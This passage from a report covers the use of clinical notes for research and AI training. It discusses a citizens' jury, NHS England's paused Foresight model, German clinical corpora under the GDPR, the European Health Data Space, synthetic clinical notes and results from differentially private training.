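Patients may not agree to the use of their notes even when the risk is low. Ford, Oswald and colleagues (2020), in *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?*, put the question to a citizens' jury, a group of ordinary people who hear evidence and then debate a policy. They chose 18 people from around Brighton out of 227 applicants to match England's population on age, gender, ethnicity, education and willingness to share medical records. Each juror received £300 for three days.

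Of the seven expert witnesses, five explained the subject neutrally, a researcher argued for sharing, and a campaigner for medical confidentiality argued for caution. The jurors also tried anonymising a health record. They then voted on the case of Tom, a 43-year-old with diabetes who later develops depression and hears voices. A university wants his records and those of similar patients.

| What the university wants | Yes | Only if patients can opt out | Only if patients opt in | No |
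|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes about diabetes | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Free text about diabetes | 4 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Free text about hearing voices | 4 | 12 | 2 | 0 |

None of the 18 jurors refused outright to share free text, but 14 would share it only if patients had a choice. No juror said that notes about mental illness needed different treatment from notes about diabetes, although earlier studies had found that people consider mental health data more sensitive.

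At the end, six jurors strongly supported using free text for research and the other twelve were fairly supportive. They were keenest on studies in which people mark up a sample of notes to develop a program that then reads the rest. Researchers use much of CRIS this way. The jurors worried, among other things, that researchers might misread offhand comments and that patients might hold things back from their doctors. The doctor's guess about Ruth's drinking in her note is an example of such a comment.

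The jurors wanted hospitals to tell patients how they use notes, let patients sit on ethics boards and keep improving the software. Ford and colleagues had asked for suggestions rather than conditions, and acknowledge that they can't tell whether the jurors would have withdrawn their support if nobody acted on the suggestions. The organisers left out commercial uses and the linking of records from different sources, so the result is weak evidence of whether the jurors would have approved of a company like Akrivia or a project like Foresight. Three jurors thought the information they were given favoured sharing.

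Two earlier juries produced similar results for health records in general. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* reports that 33 of their 34 members supported research use, with 24 wanting an opt-out, six an opt-in and three no consent process. In another consultation, people broadly supported a databank of donated notes but said they had often found mistakes in their own records.

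Some patients objected that free text was used too little, and one patient representative called the failure to use it an "atrocious waste". Ford and colleagues agree that excessive caution does harm, although nobody notices when a treatment goes undiscovered.

A recent British project gives some idea of what is lost when a model can't use clinical text. In the conference programme of the research charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK, 2025), Matthew Watson describes a model that detects skin cancer from photographs. It scored an AUROC of 0.921 with images and basic patient details, and 0.970 with images and clinical text. Some of the gain came from doctors writing down what they suspected, but the score was still 0.954 after the researchers removed those suspicions from the text.

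The other project, *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), used the records of more than two million adults in north-west England, which researchers accessed in a secure environment. The records contained only codes, so a model reviewing patients' medicines had no access to anything their doctors had written only as text.

Some data providers have become more cautious. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a national database of family doctors' records, stopped giving researchers free text in 2016. Ford and colleagues are right that a total ban is hard to justify when CRIS has operated without one for so long. But they found support for a system with openness and a way to refuse, and Foresight lacked both.

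### From hospital notes to national codes

Foresight began as a model of hospital patients. It works like a language model but predicts the next event in a patient's history instead of the next word. *Foresight* (2022) describes how its developers used software to extract disorders, symptoms, procedures and drugs from hospital records, then arranged them in a timeline for each patient. They trained separate versions on records from King's College Hospital, the South London and Maudsley trust and MIMIC-III. Given a prompt such as "43-year-old, black, female", the model could generate a whole fictional medical history.

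The national version, announced in May 2025, used codes rather than notes. According to Chris Tomlinson's summary in the HDR UK programme, the developers linked eight national datasets covering family doctors, hospitals, deaths, and COVID-19 tests and vaccinations. They turned each patient's codes into a timeline dated to the day, added age, sex and ethnicity, and trained a model with 243 million parameters from scratch. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types, recorded between November 2018 and December 2023.

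In King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), Richard Dobson, who helped lead the research, called the national data "broad but shallow" and hoped to add clinicians' notes, blood tests and scans if they became available.

Amazon and Databricks supplied computing power for the secure environment but, according to NHS England, could see neither the data nor the model. The South London trust's research centre also said that the model and the records remained under NHS control (NIHR Maudsley BRC, 2025).

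Keeping the model inside the secure environment matters because, as the American Family Cohort experiment showed, a model trained on raw records can reproduce parts of them. A table of averages is fairly easy to check before release, but nobody can read 243 million parameters and tell whether they contain a patient's information. In the HDR UK programme, Simon Thompson lists this as an unsolved problem for secure environments, along with possible controls such as limiting the number of queries. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) suggests testing models inside the environment and releasing only what researchers learn from them, such as which patients benefit from a drug. This would be much safer, but a hospital couldn't use the model to make predictions about its own patients unless it sent their records in.

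### The family doctors' objection

The dispute over Foresight was about the purpose for which researchers used patient records. Family doctors had supplied the records for research on COVID-19. In Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), a committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said nobody had told it that researchers were using the data to train an AI model.

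On 4 June, the Royal College of General Practitioners said doctors "want to be sure data isn't being used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). It added that the committee had asked NHS England to pause the project and report itself to the ICO, the data regulator. NHS England had already paused the project on 29 May, as Pulse reported in *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

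The developers maintain that Foresight was COVID-19 research. Its official title refers to patients' histories "across the COVID-19 pandemic", and Tomlinson says they tested it on hospital admissions and deaths within 30 days of infection. They also tested it on other medical events in 2023, to capture the indirect effects of the pandemic. This last argument is strained because the pandemic affected nearly every kind of care, so a permission that includes its indirect effects excludes hardly anything. The May announcement described predicting heart attacks and new diagnoses, which would give a family doctor little reason to think of COVID-19.

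Health minister Merron (2025) explained in *Medical Records*, a written answer to Parliament, that a consortium of universities could approve individual projects itself under one agreement with NHS England. A representative of the health service sat on the consortium's committee, but the independent groups that advise on the release of NHS data did not review individual projects, including Foresight. Merron listed dozens of projects, of which only Foresight was on hold.

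According to medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), NHS England then sent the consortium's pending projects to its independent advisory group, which at first did not support most of them. The group later reviewed eight rewritten projects, which did not include Foresight, and warned that any published results would have to come from work done for COVID-19 purposes. If medConfidential's account is right, the consortium's own approvals did not adequately replace outside review, so Foresight fell short of the requirement for safe projects, even though nobody has shown that any patient's data escaped.

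The regulator's view is harder to establish. medConfidential says the ICO treated NHS England, not HDR UK, as the body responsible, accepted NHS England's view that the project had a COVID-19 purpose, and found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules. ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the ICO withheld part of the correspondence between the two bodies when somebody requested it. Patients who sued would probably fail, as Matt Dinerstein did. Ford and colleagues point out that European and British courts have refused compensation for a breach of data protection law without evidence of harm.

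In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint saying that they had trained Foresight on the full dataset and begun to evaluate it, but had not asked to take any results out of the secure environment when NHS England stopped their access. Foresight was still paused when medConfidential wrote about it later. medConfidential objects that the 2025 publicity praised the model's promise before anyone outside had seen a checked result. The complaint is fair, because the case for using 57 million people's records without asking them depends on the benefit.

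medConfidential reports that the government issued a new legal direction in 2026 allowing the pandemic data to be reused for other purposes. A future project like Foresight might therefore be lawful without any connection to COVID-19, but the doctors' complaint that the records were provided on a promise of narrower use would still apply.

### Why the national opt-out may not apply

Patients in England have two main ways to opt out. Through the national data opt-out, they can tell NHS organisations not to use their confidential information for research and planning. They can also register a separate opt-out with their family doctor, which stops the practice from passing on their records for purposes other than their own care. medConfidential says that the pandemic collection excluded people who had registered the second opt-out. Their hospital records could still have reached Foresight through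 the other datasets.

The national opt-out did not apply to the pandemic collection because an exception covered the emergency. Even without an emergency, NHS England might not apply the opt-out to data that it calls de-identified, because the opt-out covers only confidential patient information, meaning information that identifies the patient. Once NHS England has replaced the name, address, birth date and NHS number with a code, it often describes the data in its register as anonymised in line with the ICO's code of practice, and the opt-out no longer applies.

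medConfidential argues that this relies on a 2012 code written for an older law, whereas the ICO now treats pseudonymised data as personal data. A patient can therefore have rights over a record under data protection law but no power to keep it out of research through the opt-out, because the two rules use different tests.

NHS England reasonably replies that researchers inside the secure environment see no names and can't bring in a list to match against the records, so the risk of re-identification might be remote enough to pass the ICO's test. However, the data is so detailed that calling it "anonymised" is hard to defend. medConfidential points out that the records keep the dates of a mother's maternity care, and that three or more births would almost certainly make her unique.

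Someone who knew the dates of birth of a woman's two children could often pick out her record, and with it every other diagnosis she has had. England has roughly 1,600 births a day. If half of the mothers who give birth on one day have another child, spread over the next four years, then on average fewer than one of them will do so on any particular later date.

The strongest argument for including everyone is that a national model can learn about rare diseases and small minorities only if it has the relevant records. A smaller dataset might miss an illness like Ruth's porphyria. But these patients have opted out, and leaving them out requires only a list that the NHS already has. Most of the Brighton jurors would have shared free text only if opt-outs were respected, and Akrivia's system shows that hospitals can apply them when they extract the data.

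CRIS can remove a patient's notes from the archive when she asks, but removing their influence from a trained model generally means retraining it without them. Patients who hear about the opt-out only after a model is announced are too late to keep their records out of that version.

The campaigners Booth and Smith (2026) warn in *medConfidential Bulletin, 22nd May 2026* that the opt-out itself may also one day become weaker. They say the government's Health Bill would create a single record for every patient, and ministers would control the rules for access to it.

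## German clinical corpora under European data protection law

CRIS and Foresight kept patients' records inside the health service, whereas some German researchers have tried to publish clinical notes that others can download. Few have succeeded. Hahn (2025), in *Clinical document corpora*, counted 32 distinct collections of real German clinical text described since 2000. At most five of them might be available to outsiders, and only two had a standard agreement for getting a copy.

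BRONCO150 contains cancer patients' discharge summaries with their sentences shuffled, and CARDIO:DE contains letters about heart patients. Anyone can download a third corpus, GraSCCo, because a doctor rewrote its letters so that they no longer describe real patients. The largest project, GeMTeX, collects notes from consenting patients at six university hospitals.

### Health data under the GDPR

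The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, treats health data as a "special category" that nobody may process unless an exception in Article 9 applies. One exception is the patient's explicit consent. Another is scientific research, provided that EU or national law allows it and the researchers protect the patients, for example by pseudonymising the records.

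The GDPR's research exception doesn't depend on consent, so Hahn overstates the law in writing that any outside use requires explicit consent. But the exception leaves a lot to national law, and German law makes it much easier for a hospital to study its own notes than to give them to others. *De-Identifying GRASCCO*, by Lohr, Matthies and colleagues, explains how this affected GeMTeX. State hospital laws, and since March 2024 a federal law on the use of health data, let a hospital de-identify notes on its own premises. The team found no sufficient legal basis for passing the pseudonymised notes to outsiders for many different projects, so it asked the patients for consent.

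In 2016 researchers assembled 3000PA, a corpus of about seven million tokens of notes on patients who had died in three German hospitals. The GDPR doesn't cover the dead, but a German doctor's duty of confidentiality continues after the patient's death. Without the patients' consent, only the hospitals and their project partners have been able to use the notes, even in de-identified form.

The other way to publish notes is to anonymize them, but regulators' 2014 guidance made this very hard. It treated a de-identified extract as personal data for as long as its holder kept the identifiable originals, and hospitals have to keep their records for years.

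### The four corpora compared

| Corpus | Size | Legal basis | Access | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONCO150 | 150 discharge summaries, about 84,000 tokens | Anonymisation, approved by the hospitals' data protection offices | Signed agreement, for twelve months at a time | No readable documents |
| CARDIO:DE | 500 letters, 993,143 tokens | Each patient's written consent | Signed agreement and approval of the project | One specialty, one letter per patient |
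| GraSCCo | 63 letters, 43,667 tokens | The letters describe no real patient | Open download | Unreliable medicine |
| GeMTeX | Over 15,000 documents, 20 million tokens in February 2026 | Each patient's broad consent to research | Study protocol and ethics approval | Slow to build and to obtain |

### BRONCO150

The summaries in BRONCO150 concern patients with liver cancer or melanoma at hospitals in Berlin and Tübingen. The team collected them retrospectively, and identifiers were removed by hand. *A distributable German clinical corpus containing cardiovascular clinical routine doctor's letters* (Richter-Pechanski, Wiesenbach and colleagues, 2023) reports that the BRONCO150 team shuffled the sentences to satisfy the data protection officers and the ethics committee.

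BRONCO150 has roughly 68 sentences per patient, mixed with those of 149 others. If Ruth's summary were in it, a reader might still find the sentence about sleeping in her sister's basement, but nothing would connect it to the porphyria or the seizure. The mixing protects her well against someone who recognises one fact and wants to learn the rest. It doesn't separate facts within one sentence, so the doctor's suspicion about the wine would still appear beside the statement that she had left her husband.

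Shuffling the sentences does little harm to a program that learns to spot drug names, because most of the evidence is within each sentence. The team keeps another 50 summaries secret and tests other researchers' programs on them. The best program listed on Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *BRONCO150* page scores 94.7 out of 100 for medicines and 80.8 for diagnoses, on a measure that combines recall and precision.

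A program can't learn from BRONCO150 which section a sentence came from, or whether a drug came before or after a symptom. It also can't learn to summarise, because that requires complete documents with coherent summaries.

Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Data Usage Agreement for the Berlin-Tübingen-Oncology Corpus (BRONCO150)* (2021) permits only non-commercial research on extracting information from clinical documents. Users agree not to reconstruct the original discharge summaries or identify any patient, doctor or hospital. They may keep only one copy, must delete it after twelve months unless they sign again, and may not send the text to outside services such as online translators. MIMIC's agreement is looser on all these points except identification.

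### CARDIO:DE

For the CARDIO:DE corpus, a study assistant at Heidelberg University Hospital obtained consent from 500 heart patients between 2020 and 2021, and the next letter the hospital wrote about each patient was included. Richter-Pechanski and colleagues call collecting consent "time consuming and tedious", but it allowed them to publish whole letters with the sentences in order.

The team still removed the identifiers. A neural model made the first pass, then clinical experts checked every letter and replaced any identifiers it had missed with placeholders. The team shifted the dates in each letter by a random amount but kept the weekday and season. They raised the ages of patients over 80 by more than 300 years. They also deleted unusual laboratory results, heights and weights, because an extreme value can identify someone. A result like Ruth's sodium of 118 might be deleted, although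 it explains her seizure.

The corpus is less rich than its million tokens suggest, because about 58 per cent of its paragraphs are laboratory results. Most letters include a section on the course of the illness, much like the Brief Hospital Course, so a model could be trained to write that section from the rest of the letter. But the corpus has none of the daily notes that a real summary draws on.

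Applicants describe their project and name the person who maintains the computer that will hold the files. Each user signs the agreement, which forbids identifying or contacting patients. The study director takes at least a week to decide on an application.

### GraSCCo

GraSCCo's letters are based on existing documents, although its creators call the corpus synthetic. According to Modersohn, Schulz and colleagues in *GRASCCO*, Stefan Schulz, a doctor in Graz, started with de-identified discharge summaries from Germany and Austria, published case reports, and summaries already on the web, some of which still contained identifiers.

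Schulz then changed the names, often along with the patient's sex, replaced the places with invented ones and moved every date into the future. Each medically relevant sentence got at least one false fact, such as a different drug or test result. Passages were moved between letters, especially where a case was unusual. A second round removed regional expressions that might reveal where a letter came from. Schulz judged when each letter was safe to publish.

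This method treats unusual facts as a privacy risk, which the other methods mostly don't. Ruth might be rewritten as a man with gallstones who drives a tram, and no neighbour would recognise her. But some of the rewritten letters make no medical sense, and Schulz (2022), in *GraSCCo*, warns that they can train models of clinical language but not models of medicine. A summariser could learn from them how German doctors write, but it might also learn the wrong drug for a disease.

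Modersohn and colleagues compared GraSCCo with real notes using measures they admit were simple, such as sentence counts and the number of medical terms. Some of its letters resembled real discharge summaries, and others were closer to textbook cases. With only 63 letters, GraSCCo is more useful for testing software than for training it, and GeMTeX used it to rehearse de-identification.

### GeMTeX

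GeMTeX began in June 2023 with about €7 million of federal funding until August 2026, according to the Medical Informatics Initiative, the national programme it belongs to. Its six hospitals, in Munich, Leipzig, Essen, Berlin, Dresden and Erlangen, ask patients at admission for "broad consent", which covers research projects not yet planned.

At first most of the hospitals had too few consents. *Building the Infrastructure for the German Medical Text Corpus Project (GeMTeX)* (Faller, Lohr and colleagues, 2025) reports that the total later passed 40,000, which is good evidence that asking patients can work on a large scale. But it doesn't reach everyone. Ruth arrived confused and had a seizure, so she couldn't have given valid consent at admission, and a hospital that never asked again would leave out the patients who were sickest on arrival.

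Commercial software marks the identifiers in each note, two trained medical students separately check the marks, and a curator rechecks a sample. The team adapted the American list of identifiers and added occupation, so Ruth's job as a school bus driver would be removed but the porphyria would remain. Lohr and colleagues suggest deleting notes about people so well known that the events described would identify them, which would have protected Governor Weld.

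A program then replaces each identifier with a surrogate, so "Inge Schmidt" might become "Tina Meyer". It also rounds birth dates to the start of the quarter. Birth quarter and sex give about 624 combinations over 78 years of life, so in a city of 600,000 nearly 1,000 people would share each combination. That blocks Sweeney's attack, although a rare diagnosis could still narrow the group to one person.

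In an interview for the Medical Informatics Initiative, Christina Lohr says that a language model did no better than guessing when the team asked it to re-identify texts treated this way. But the texts came from GraSCCo, whose letters do not describe real people, so the test is weak evidence on whether an acquaintance could recognise a real patient.

*Developing the German Medical Text Corpus (GeMTeX)* (Hofenbitzer, Lohr and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hospitals had de-identified more than 15,000 documents by February 2026. Hahn gives the target as more than 150,000 documents. Annotators had marked the medical content of only about 300 documents. Researchers who want access must submit a study protocol and an ethics board's decision on it, according to the Technical University of Munich's *German Medical Text Corpus (GeMTeX)*.

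### EDPS v SRB

GeMTeX's hospitals keep the key that links each note to its patient. On 4 September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in EDPS v SRB that whether such data are personal in a recipient's hands depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify anyone. The ruling rejected what had been the safe assumption when the hospitals planned the project, that the notes would remain personal data wherever they went.

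After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them their comments would be shared. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed with them, but a lower court annulled its decision.

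The Court of Justice of the EU made two other findings that matter for clinical notes:

- Someone's opinion is necessarily personal data about the person who holds it. The doctor's suspicion about the wine is therefore data about the doctor as well as about Ruth.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the original holder knows when collecting it. The SRB should have mentioned Deloitte even if Deloitte could never have identified anyone.

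Under the court's earlier rulings, the test of whether a recipient can reasonably identify anyone excludes methods that are illegal or would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. A university that receives GeMTeX notes without the key might therefore hold anonymous data. It is less certain how much a signed promise not to identify anyone adds, because the promise is a contract and not a law. A corpus on an open website reaches everyone, including people like Ruth's husband, who need no key to identify someone. The judgment thus helps controlled sharing much more than open publication.

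A German hospital still needs a legal basis for passing clinical notes on, so consent can matter. It would also have to tell patients in advance if it planned to send coded notes to a company like Google. That rule would have helped the University of Chicago's patients, although it gives patients no right to refuse the transfer.

The law is still changing. The court sent the case back to the lower court. On 7 July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation to replace the 2014 guidance. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the draft follows the court's approach. The public could comment until 30 October.

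In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would write a version of this test into the GDPR's definition of personal data. The package would also add an exception for sensitive data that remains in AI training sets despite efforts to remove it. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS urged legislators to reject the new definition because they thought it went beyond the court's ruling and would weaken data protection.

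### When a trained model is anonymous

Some German teams that couldn't publish their notes have published models trained on them, which Hahn calls "unexplored legal territory". The EDPB had addressed in general terms whether models trained on personal data are anonymous in its Opinion 28/2024 of 17 December 2024, which Ireland's regulator requested. It rejected the idea that a model is always anonymous because it stores only parameters.

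Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract data about the people in the training set from the model itself or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must judge each model separately and consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

A hospital that wanted to publish a summariser as anonymous would have to document its case. The opinion suggests several kinds of evidence:

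- how the developers chose the training data, and what they removed from it;
- whether they used training methods that limit memorisation, such as differential privacy;
- how well the model resisted attacks, including membership inference and attempts to make it repeat its training text;
- what controls limit its outputs, and who can use it.

The family practice model in the American Family Cohort experiment would clearly fail, since appointment details were enough to make it copy patients' notes. A summariser trained on de-identified notes would have a better chance. But the hospital couldn't rely on an average score, because a model that exposes only a few patients still contains personal data about them. Under the opinion, the necessary testing also depends on the setting, so a model for a hospital's own staff needs less testing than one that anybody can download.

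If the hospital can't show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR applies to the model, including patients' rights over their data. Even if it can, it still needs a legal basis for training the model. The opinion expressly doesn't analyse the special rules on health data, which leaves a gap for hospitals.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, Regulation 2025/327, will let researchers access records without relying on consent. It came into force on 26 March 2025. Most of its rules on secondary use, meaning uses other than the patient's own care, apply from 26 March 2029, but the rules for some kinds of data, such as genetic data, apply from 2031. The Commission has until March 2027 to adopt many of the detailed rules.

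Hospitals and other holders will have to make listed kinds of data available. The list includes data from electronic health records, not only coded fields, so it can cover discharge summaries and other free text. An access body in each country will decide on applications to use the data. Permitted purposes include scientific research and training AI systems, for companies as well as universities. The regulation bans uses such as advertising, or decisions that disadvantage someone in job offers or insurance.

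Applicants get anonymised data unless they can show that they need pseudonymised data. Most research on clinical notes probably will need it, because removing every detail that might identify a patient would also remove much of the medical information. Applicants must use pseudonymised records in a secure environment like those British researchers already use, and may take out only non-personal data. Trying to identify a patient can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

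Opinion 28/2024 therefore matters to anyone who trains a model in the environment, because the model could leave only if its developers showed that it was anonymous. Otherwise it would have to stay inside, as Foresight did.

Patients will be able to opt out at any time without giving a reason, and to reverse that decision later. This is simpler for hospitals than the German consent route, and it would include patients who were too ill to sign a form. It also protects patients less, because people who never hear about the scheme will be in it. An opt-out doesn't affect permits that access bodies have already issued, and it works only where someone can still identify the patient's data in the dataset. Countries may also pass laws that override an opt-out for certain public interest purposes.

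## Synthetic Hospital and other invented records

Consent, opt-outs and secure environments protect notes about real people. A synthetic note should need less protection because a program writes it about a patient who does not exist. Researchers can post such notes openly online, as they did with the letters a doctor rewrote by hand for GraSCCo. But if the program learned from real notes, the notes it invents may contain details about real patients.

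### Charts built from exam questions

In September 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released Synthetic Hospital, a set of 1,268 invented patients with 5,602 visits between them. They started from practice questions for the American medical licensing exam, most of which describe a patient and ask for the diagnosis or the next step. They used no real patient records (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026, *Synthetic Hospital*).

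Kimi 2.5, a Chinese language model, first listed the diagnoses and findings in each question, and software matched them to standard medical codes. A program then combined questions into one patient if the people in them were of the same sex and similar age and shared a diagnosis. Kimi then wrote a background for each patient, put the visits in order and reworded the later notes so that they mentioned earlier ones. Patient 1973 combines three questions, one about a 52-year-old man and two about 58-year-old men, all with diabetes. In the finished chart, he is a 58-year-old who has a burst appendix, a diabetic crisis eight months later and respiratory failure eight months after that.

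This method lets a program check a model's answers. A real chart contains only what the staff wrote down, so if a model lists kidney disease that no doctor recorded, the model may have made a mistake or noticed something the doctors missed. In Synthetic Hospital, the correct diagnoses come from the exam questions, and the researchers set them before Kimi wrote any of the linking text.

The answers still depend partly on Kimi's judgement. It chose the "key" findings, and a summary scores points for mentioning up to 20 of them. For patient 1973, the list reaches 20 before it gets to his third stay, so a summary could mention everything on it and leave out his respiratory failure. Kimi also gave him a past appendix removal, which makes a burst appendix at his first visit hard to explain.

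Park and colleagues tested ten models, all older than today's strongest. Seven doctors did the same tasks for 13 of the patients. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Best model | Average doctor |
|---|---|---|
| List the patient's diagnoses | 0.73 (Kimi 2.5) | 0.66 |
| Summarise the chart | 0.55 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.05 |
| Pick out five relevant sections | 0.83 (GPT-5.3) | 0.89 |
| Work out what a vague scan request is asking | 0.52 (GPT-5.3) | 0.28 |

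The best doctor scored 0.89 for diagnoses, well above any model, but the doctors scored only 0.05 for summaries. Doctors don't normally write summaries that name 20 separate findings, so this test probably rewards exhaustive lists, and a high score is weak evidence that a summary would help the next doctor. The types of mistake are more informative than the scores. The models almost never invented a finding, but they left out about half of the listed ones.

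### The 53 per cent test

Park and colleagues also asked ten doctors to tell invented charts from real ones. Each doctor read five charts from Synthetic Hospital and five from MIMIC-IV. Together they were right 53 times out of 100, about as often as if they had guessed.

Before the test, the researchers converted the MIMIC charts to Synthetic Hospital's format. Software wrote abbreviated laboratory results out in full, filled some gaps left by de-identification, and dropped any section that only one set of charts could have. The invented charts lost their social histories, because MIMIC blanks out that section, and the real ones lost the doctor's assessment and plan. These changes were sensible, since the doctors would otherwise have recognised the layout, but they mean the result covers only the medical content of five invented charts. The doctors never compared the sections where a doctor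 like Ruth's would write about the wine and the husband.

### How real patients get into invented notes

No patient's record went into Synthetic Hospital, so nobody can find a real patient in it. The same is true of 70 hospital patients invented by NHS England's data science team. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team took ages and other basic details from a simulator, chose the reasons for admission by hand and had GPT-4o write 20 to 50 notes for each patient. The team gave GPT-4o nothing from a hospital's records, though it might still repeat something about a real person from its general training data.

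Other teams show a model real or de-identified notes and ask for more like them. Suppose a hospital removes the ten identifiers from Ruth's summary and uses it as an example. The model might write about Diane, a 49-year-old bus driver with porphyria who is sleeping at her sister's house. Diane is invented, but Ruth's husband would recognise Ruth in the note. A reviewer who knew the notes were synthetic might not look for real people in them.

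Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, measured how the contents of a prompt affect whether a model repeats identifiers from the original note. They extracted a list of key phrases from each of the 1,304 notes in the 2014 i2b2 corpus and had models write a new note from each list. A version of Llama 3.1 repeated an identifier from the original note in 27 cases when they removed the identifiers from the lists, and in 293 cases when they left them in.

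A third method is to train the model on real notes, but the model may memorise and repeat them, as the family practice model did when Ronaghi and colleagues gave it appointment details. It is safer for a hospital to publish only the invented notes and keep the model, because outsiders then can't choose the prompts, but the notes alone can still reveal something. Mustaquim (2025), in *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, attacked synthetic data from healthcare, finance and other fields without access to the model that produced it. The attack finds clusters of similar synthetic records and uses them as stand-ins for similar real records to infer who was in the training data.

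An earlier study, from 2024, found a similar problem in clinical notes. It compared synthetic and de-identified notes and shared some authors with the i2b2 study. De-identification did not prevent membership inference, and synthetic notes good enough to replace real ones in training carried a similar risk.

### LusoClin's distance test

The Portuguese dataset *LusoClin* (Lopes and Félix, 2026) involved both kinds of exposure. Lopes and Félix trained a small Llama model on 1,000 Brazilian clinical notes and 281 neurology cases from Portugal, then showed it up to four of the Brazilian notes each time they asked for a new note. The dataset has 54,518 notes in European Portuguese, which has very little public clinical text.

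To check privacy, Lopes and Félix turned 1,000 of the invented notes and the 1,000 real Brazilian notes into vectors and measured how similar each invented note was to each real one, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. The average similarity was 0.05. They compared this with a cut-off of 0.5 from a study of tabular data and called the result strong evidence that the invented notes protect privacy.

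An average similarity score across a million pairs of notes can't rule out that an invented note copies a real one. If one did so word for word, that pair would score 1 and the average would hardly change. The real notes' average similarity to one another was only 0.14 on a similar measure, so even a dataset made entirely of copies would probably have passed. A better test would find the closest real note to each of the 54,518 invented ones and have someone read the closest pairs.

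The patients are probably safe anyway, because the source notes were already anonymised and available to researchers. Patients wouldn't have that protection if a hospital ran the same test on its own raw notes.

The notes also have faults. Lopes and Félix generated 100,000 notes and discarded almost half, mainly because a classifier judged the language to be Brazilian Portuguese. They removed others that repeated the prompt's instructions or weren't clinical notes. Doctors and medical students then judged a sample taken before the final clean-up. Of the 57 synthetic notes that two people read, both readers called 32 synthetic and only three real. Readers complained of medical errors, missing information and passages that made no sense. But they were also suspicious of real notes. Of 14, both readers called four synthetic and two real.

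### Differential privacy and its epsilon

Tests like these can find a copied patient but can't prove that there isn't one. Differential privacy takes another approach, which is to limit how much any one record can affect the result. In its simplest form, the rule is:

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

A is the computation, such as training a model and having it write notes. D and D′ are two sets of records that differ by one record, and S is any group of possible results. The developer chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives stronger privacy.

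Suppose a model trained without Ruth's note has a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing about a bus driver with porphyria. The table shows how high that chance could be if her note were in the training data.

| ε | Largest possible increase | Highest chance with Ruth's note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.03% |
| 4 | 55 times | 0.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 30% |

These are upper limits, and the real increase is usually far smaller. But an ε of 8, which researchers often use, guarantees much less than the phrase "differentially private" suggests.

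Training normally adjusts a model's parameters after each small batch of notes. In private training, the software calculates each note's adjustment separately and scales down any that exceeds a fixed size. It then adds random noise to the total before changing the parameters. An unusual note like Ruth's can't change the model much, and the noise hides most of the remaining effect. Every step weakens the privacy protection slightly, so the software adds up the loss and reports one ε for the whole training run. People can then generate any number of notes without raising ε. Developers also accept a small δ (delta), which is roughly the probability that the limit fails.

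A differential privacy guarantee covers whatever the developer counts as one record, which is often one note. The i2b2 corpus has more than four notes per patient on average. For a patient with four notes, an ε of 1 per note becomes an ε of 4, so the most that the patient's data can raise the probability of any output goes from 2.7 times to 55 times. The guarantee also does little to hide facts that appear in many people's notes. For example, a model can learn the name of a doctor who signed 200 notes without violating it.

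### What private training did to i2b2 notes

Sarkar and colleagues trained GPT-2 and two Llama models on the i2b2 notes with an ε of 1, 4 or 8, and without privacy protection. This table gives the number of notes, out of 1,304, for which the model repeated an identifier from the original when prompted with a list of key phrases with the identifiers removed.

| Training | Llama 3.1 | Llama 2 | GPT-2 |
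|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 27 | 13 | 15 |
| ε = 4 | 32 | 16 | 20 |
| ε = 8 | 30 | 19 | 28 |
| No privacy protection | 29 | 25 | 49 |

Training with differential privacy cut leaks from GPT-2 by about 70 per cent at an ε of 1 and about 40 per cent at an ε of 8, but made no clear difference to leaks from Llama 3.1. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that differential privacy alone doesn't make notes safe under HIPAA, and recommend removing identifiers before training and checking the output afterwards.

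The advice is sound, but the count probably includes some lucky guesses. In one example from Sarkar and colleagues, the original patient worked at "Alaska Air", the prompt included "continues to work at Alaska", and the model wrote "Alaska Airlines". A model that had never trained on the note could easily have written that too. They suspect that much of what they counted comes from the models' general training. Unlike the team behind the Munich study of discharge summaries, they didn't check by running the same prompts on models that hadn't been trained on the notes.

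The loss of usefulness also varied by model. Privacy protection cut the share of prompt phrases that appeared in GPT-2's notes from 24 per cent to about 5 per cent, while Llama 3.1's share stayed at about 20 per cent. These scores only measure how closely the invented text matches the original. Nobody used the notes to train a coding or summarising tool, and no doctor judged them, so we can't tell from the study how much less useful private training would make the notes to a hospital.

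### Rewriting records to remove the patient

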